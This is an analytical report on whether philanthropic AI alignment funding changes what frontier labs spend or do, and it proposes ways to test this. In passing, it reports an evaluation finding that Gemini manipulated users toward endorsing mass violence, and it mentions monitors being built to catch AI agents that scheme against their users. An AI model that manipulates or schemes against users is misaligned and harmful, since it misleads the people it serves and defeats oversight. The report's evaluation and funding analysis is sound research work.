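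Economists have also studied companies that hire researchers to keep them away from competitors. *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?*, by Akcigit and Goldschlag, models an established company that pays an inventor more than a startup would, then leaves the inventor's idea unused. *Defensive Hiring* argues that established companies hire researchers partly to raise the wages that new competitors must pay, and that this works best when researchers are scarce. Alignment nonprofits rarely compete with labs for customers, so labs have less reason to hire researchers just to keep them from nonprofits. But the public still loses an independent critic when a lab hires an outside evaluator, even if the lab only wants their skills.

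### Can the field absorb billions of dollars?

People who doubt that alignment could use billions of dollars point to the shortage of researchers. The growth in grants during 2026 partly tests that claim. 80,000 Hours reports that Coefficient Giving gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. Those figures must be based on a broader definition of AI safety than the $220 million estimate for all philanthropic funding in 2025.

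If Coefficient Giving carries out its plan, the field will receive an extra $600 million in a year. Suppose half of that went on staff who cost $300,000 each, including overheads. It would pay for 1,000 more people, about three times as many as MATS can train in a year. Graduates of other programmes and experienced recruits from industry could fill some of those jobs. The money for any jobs left unfilled would raise pay or sit in nonprofits' bank accounts.

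Grantees can spend money on compute faster than on hiring. Resolution's $160 million grant, for example, is partly for GPUs and tokens, which a nonprofit can buy without training anyone. But extra compute is useful only if there are enough people, or good enough AI agents, to decide what to do with it.

Funders also need staff to choose the grants. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time, but describes this as a low-confidence guess that took 20 minutes. If they gave away $1 billion a year, each would handle an average of $17 million to $33 million. Hazell worked at Coefficient Giving until early 2026 and regularly saw promising proposals wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them properly. Coefficient Giving also paused an open call for AI governance projects, partly so that its staff could spend more time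 looking for projects to fund.

Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker there would probably give out more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, the money would usually go unspent for another year. Both Hazell and 80,000 Hours want to persuade readers to become grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Still, the paused call and the delayed proposals are good evidence that staff time limits what the largest funder can do.

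The shortage of grantmakers should be the cheapest one to fix. Thirty more grantmakers at $300,000 each would cost $9 million a year, and at Muehlhauser's rate they could give away $900 million. But good grantmakers need to know the field well, and Hazell particularly wants people with technical skills to consider the job. Some of those people would have to give up alignment research to take it.

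Coefficient Giving more than doubled its planned giving in a year, but MATS took about seven years to grow from a $250,000 grant into a programme that trains hundreds of people each year. A funder who expects to have billions of dollars in 2028 therefore has good reason to pay for mentors, training places and grantmakers now.

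## What does AI funding itself show, and how could it be tested?

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether alignment grants change what frontier labs spend or do. The nearest thing to an estimate is a set of forecasts made by an AI system at FutureSearch, a forecasting company. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, written by a FutureSearch employee, describes how the system assessed 18 AI safety proposals. For each one, it estimated the chance, with and without a donation, that outsiders would by the end of 2028 take some costly, public step based on the project's new work.

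One proposal came from Transluce, which makes tools for evaluating AI models. The system estimated a 21% chance that two labs or government safety institutes would document their use of these tools if the donor gave nothing, and a 31% chance if the donor gave the full $1.96 million. That 10-point gain is close to the nine points Howell measured for energy startups and venture capital. But it is a software guess based on about 39 web pages per proposal, so it is more useful for planning a study than as evidence that grants work.

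The other evidence comes from individual cases in which labs added money to an outside fund or acted on an outside result.

### Lab money in the Alignment Project

Britain's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, philanthropies and companies, including Anthropic. CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation that helps fund the project, reported that Amazon's cloud division would also provide up to £5 million in computing credits. In February 2026 the project announced another £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

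Private money followed public money here, which looks like crowding in. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the contribution "complements our internal alignment work". But only OpenAI knows what it would otherwise have done with the money. If it had already set aside $7.5 million for outside alignment research, the fund changed only who chose the projects. The sum is also too small to show up in OpenAI's accounts, since it equals about 80 minutes of the company's planned compute spending in 2026.

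The contribution probably increased the number of outside projects. OpenAI said it had no influence on the selection and that its money would pay for more of the proposals reviewers had already vetted. At the average of £450,000 per project, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects instead of 60.

It is too early to know whether labs will use the results. Some projects are also far from any product, such as a study by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris of the rules and incentives around AI systems. Another project, at Stanford, is testing a training algorithm whose results should be easier to predict. UK AISI notes that the team will also check whether a related change to the model speeds up training. If a lab adopted the algorithm for its speed, anyone counting adopted methods would record a success for alignment funding, even though the lab wanted a more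 capable model.

The extra money has not yet led to a regular programme. In February the government promised a second round for that summer, but an undated notice on the UK AI Security Institute's website for *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

### A fund that labs and philanthropists started together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. In late 2023 they and several philanthropic partners set up the AI Safety Fund, with over $10 million in combined funding. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that together received more than $5 million. One, by Apollo Research, is developing monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. Many of the others deal with biological or cyber risks.

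The fund is evidence that competing labs will pay for some shared safety research. Because labs and philanthropists both joined at the start, it doesn't show that the philanthropists drew in the labs' money. The labs may have attracted the philanthropists, or each group might have spent the same amount without the other. The companies also haven't made the fund a large or regular source of grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists January 2025 as the closing date for the latest call for proposals, and the forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow, urgent projects.

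FAR.AI, one of the 11 recipients, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists mostly philanthropies as the main supporters, so the commitments are not clear evidence of follow-on investment. The list also includes the AI Safety Fund, so part of the $30 million is probably the grant itself.

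### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million for general support. OpenAI now plans to spend that amount on compute about every five hours.

Judged only by follow-on investment, this grant would be among the most successful ever made. But OpenAI might have raised its later billions without it, and has spent much of that money on making AI more capable. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) thought the grant looked terrible in hindsight and wanted the funder to discuss publicly what had gone wrong.

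The grant may also have helped alignment research. Christiano was working on RLHF at OpenAI that year, and general support can pay anyone's salary. That flexibility also means an outsider can't work out which research the $30 million added. A grant for a named project, with a record of what OpenAI had planned to spend on it before the grant, would have been much easier to evaluate.

### An outside test that changed Google's model

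FAR.AI built the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which tests whether a model will try to talk people into harmful beliefs. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused the same request when asked directly. After FAR.AI disclosed the problem, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

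Of the four cases, this one gives the strongest evidence of crowding in, because Google seems to have done additional safety work in response to an outsider's finding. It fits the earlier suggestion that labs may test more when outsiders find problems. But Google might have found the fault itself a few months later, and it may have moved staff from other safety work to fix it. Founders Pledge says Google is the only major lab whose published safety framework tracks manipulation as a formal capability, so another lab might have done less.

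Founders Pledge also had a reason to emphasise the success, because it was explaining why it had given FAR.AI $500,000. That grant came after the result and pays for new tests for the EU's AI Office, so it can't have caused Google's response.

### Does money arrive before the research or after it?

One AI safety writer published a dataset in 2026 that covers many more cases. It records 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, papers and the founding of organisations, along with yearly counts of papers on 23 topics. If grants usually came first, that would at least be compatible with crowding in.

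Neither funding nor research consistently came first. Donors were paying for research on controlling untrustworthy AI by 2021, before the number of papers on it rose. But specialist groups were working on tests of dangerous capabilities by 2022 and 2023, and the dataset has no individual grants for that work until 2024. It then records about $97 million, nearly all in 2024 and 2025 and mostly from new government institutes.

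Interpretability is the most extreme case. Papers on the topic rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, while the dataset contains only about $1 million in grants for it. That is 37 times as many papers per dollar as the field's average. This must be partly because the dataset leaves out the labs' own budgets, since Anthropic published much of the best-known work. The $1 million may also leave out general grants to organisations that do some interpretability.

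The interpretability figures suggest that a topic can grow quickly with little outside funding when labs are interested in it. They don't show whether more grants would have led labs to do more or less. The paper counts are rough because they depend on keyword searches that the writer widened over time. A single grant can also distort the funding figures, as in 2017, when the $30 million for OpenAI made up about 70% of what Open Philanthropy gave to technical AI safety.

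The dataset also lists about $268 million of venture investment in five startups. Four of them work on AI security, which businesses already buy. The fifth, the interpretability company Goodfire, raised $50 million. Howell's findings should apply best to these companies, but the dataset doesn't link these investments to earlier grants.

### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

Howell's method could give a much better answer. A researcher would apply it to an alignment funder's ranked list of applicants and follow, for perhaps two years, those who narrowly won or narrowly missed funding.

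| Outcome | What to count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab adoption** | Methods or tests that a frontier lab confirms it has used | Labs may use outside work without saying so |
| **Lab hiring** | Team members who take alignment jobs at a frontier lab | The lab may have hired them anyway |
| **Follow-on investment** | Money from investors and labs | Donations must be counted separately, since they aren't private R&D |

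The method needs a cut-off that has little to do with quality, as the energy competitions had, but many alignment funders don't have one. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million but was willing to spend much more if the applications were good enough. It also judged proposals as they arrived instead of ranking them together. It therefore rejected proposals because it thought they weren't good enough, not because the money had run out.

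Coefficient Giving has since moved further from this model. Luke Muehlhauser (username lukeprog) explains that its AI teams now spend more time identifying gaps and recruiting founders to fill them. That may well produce better projects, but there are no rejected applicants to compare the recruited founders with.

The Alignment Project is closer to what a researcher would need. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a final assessment by a panel but also lets each funder score applications by its own criteria, so there may be several rankings instead of one. A comparison of applicants who made the shortlist with those who didn't would be harder to interpret, because everyone on the shortlist got four weeks of help from an expert, which could improve a project even if it never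 won a grant.

### How many applicants would the test need?

Suppose labs adopt work from 10% of rejected applicants, and a grant raises this to 19%, the same increase that Howell found for venture capital. A researcher would usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of applicants needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

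where p₁ and p₂ are the two adoption rates, 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 sets the chance of detection. With 10% and 19%, this is 7.85 × 0.2439 / 0.0081, or about 236.

That is the number for a simple random trial. Several likely complications would raise it:

| Change to the simple trial | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|
| **None** | 236 |
| **All three outcomes count equally** | 315 |
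| **40% of rejected applicants get similar money elsewhere** | 730 |
| **The grant raises adoption by only 4.5 points** | 830 |
| **A cut-off replaces random selection** | 945 |

The second row allows for the greater risk of a false positive when a researcher tests three outcomes instead of one. The last row is larger because higher-ranked applicants may be better anyway, so the researcher has to fit a line through the results on each side of the cut-off and measure the gap between the two lines at that point. Estimating the end of a line is less precise than estimating an average. If the applicants' ranks are evenly spread, the same precision requires four times as many people.

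No single year of alignment grants comes close to 945 winners. With the Alignment Project's 60 winners and 41 rejected finalists, even a simple comparison would have only about a 26% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 19%. For an 80% chance, the grants would need to raise adoption to about 31%. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 226 grants that Coefficient Giving published in 2025, apparently across two of its funds. At that rate, reaching 945 winners would take more than four years, even if the funder had ranked every applicant.

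The best existing records may belong to the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing. It has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. In the year to March 2023, it made 263 grants from 878 applications. If its rejection rate was similar in other years, it would have about 1,900 unsuccessful applications. Comparing these with its grants would give a slightly more than 80% chance of detecting a nine-point effect, even if the comparison used a funding cut-off.

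But the fund's average grant was only about $43,000, so an effect of nine points is probably too much to expect. If the true effect were half as large, the chance of detecting it would fall to about 36%. The fund also supported work other than alignment, and some people applied more than once. A researcher would still learn something from these records if the fund kept its reviewers' scores. Its successor should preserve them.

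*Science Utopia* (2026) illustrates how uncertain the answer could be. It simulated three research communities of 500 AI agents each and compared narrow winners with narrow losers over three years. Winning changed later funding by −1.5 units, with a 95% confidence interval from −14.5 to +11.5, so the grants could have helped or hurt. Simulated researchers are no guide to how real ones behave, but a real study should also follow applicants who stop competing for funding. The simulation's comparison left them out, so it could not show whether losing a grant makes people leave the field, which is one of the effects a funder most wants to know about.

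A small lottery would avoid the problem with ranks. Suppose a funder has 50 borderline proposals a year and can fund 25 of them. If it chose those 25 at random, it would take nearly ten years to reach 236 funded and 236 rejected proposals, but ten such funders together could do it in about a year. The funders would still accept the proposals they liked best and reject the weakest, so they would give up little by using a lottery.

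### What labs and funders would have to disclose

Funders would need to share the ranking of every applicant, the reviewers' scores, the cut-off and any exceptions to it. They could give rejected applicants' names to a researcher in confidence, since some would not want others to know they had applied. Grant agreements could also require winners to report later investment and any contact with labs. The Alignment Project already requires a final report on each project's findings, but rejected applicants don't write one, so a researcher would need to survey winners and rejected applicants in the same way.

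Labs would need to say which outside methods and tests they had used, which they had tried and dropped, and roughly when their own work on the same problem began. Without that date, no one could tell whether a lab that adopted an outsider's monitor had no plans for one or was about to finish its own. Labs could give this information to an auditor if they did not want rivals to see it.

Even perfect records of adoption would not show how much labs spend. To show that, a lab would have to publish its alignment staff, compute and budget every year, broken down by topic and using consistent definitions. Anthropic's accounts are not detailed enough for this.

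Regulation could produce better figures. Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project that labs should devote a minimum share of their compute to transparent safety research. Enforcing the rule would require measuring that share. The rule would also limit crowding out, because a lab already at the minimum couldn't cut its safety compute when a grant arrived. The lab could still replace useful safety research with work that merely counts towards the minimum.

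### Other ways to find out

A funder that doesn't want to reject applicants at random could instead randomize when they start. Suppose 60 teams have won computing credits. The funder could hold a lottery to give half of them access in January and the rest in July, then compare the two groups' progress in June.

Random start dates would solve a problem in *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), which linked credit programmes to scientists' use of closed AI models. The scientists who applied for credits may have already wanted to use those models, and the data couldn't separate this from any effect of the credits. With only 30 teams in each group, though, the comparison could detect only large differences. Six months is also often too short for a lab to adopt a result, though it is long enough to see an increase in experiments.

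A researcher could also copy the NIH patent studies, using the documents that labs publish with new models. They could list every outside method or test that these documents cite, then trace who paid for it. As with patents, citations alone wouldn't show that the funding made a difference. The researcher would also need to find topics that received unexpected money, such as the extra £12 million for the Alignment Project, and check whether labs later cited more work on those topics from any source. Labs can choose what to cite, so this would work better if they agreed in advance to list everything they had used.

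An evaluator could also test how labs respond to outside findings without waiting for hundreds of grants. If it found 500 minor faults in a lab's model, it could report a random half immediately and the other half three months later. If the lab fixed many more of the first half in those three months, the reports must have changed what it worked on. The evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share fixed from 10% to 19%, provided the lab fixed the faults separately. It should report anything dangerous immediately, so the results might not apply to the most serious problems. The evaluator also couldn't tell whether the lab had hired more people to make the repairs or moved staff from other safety work.
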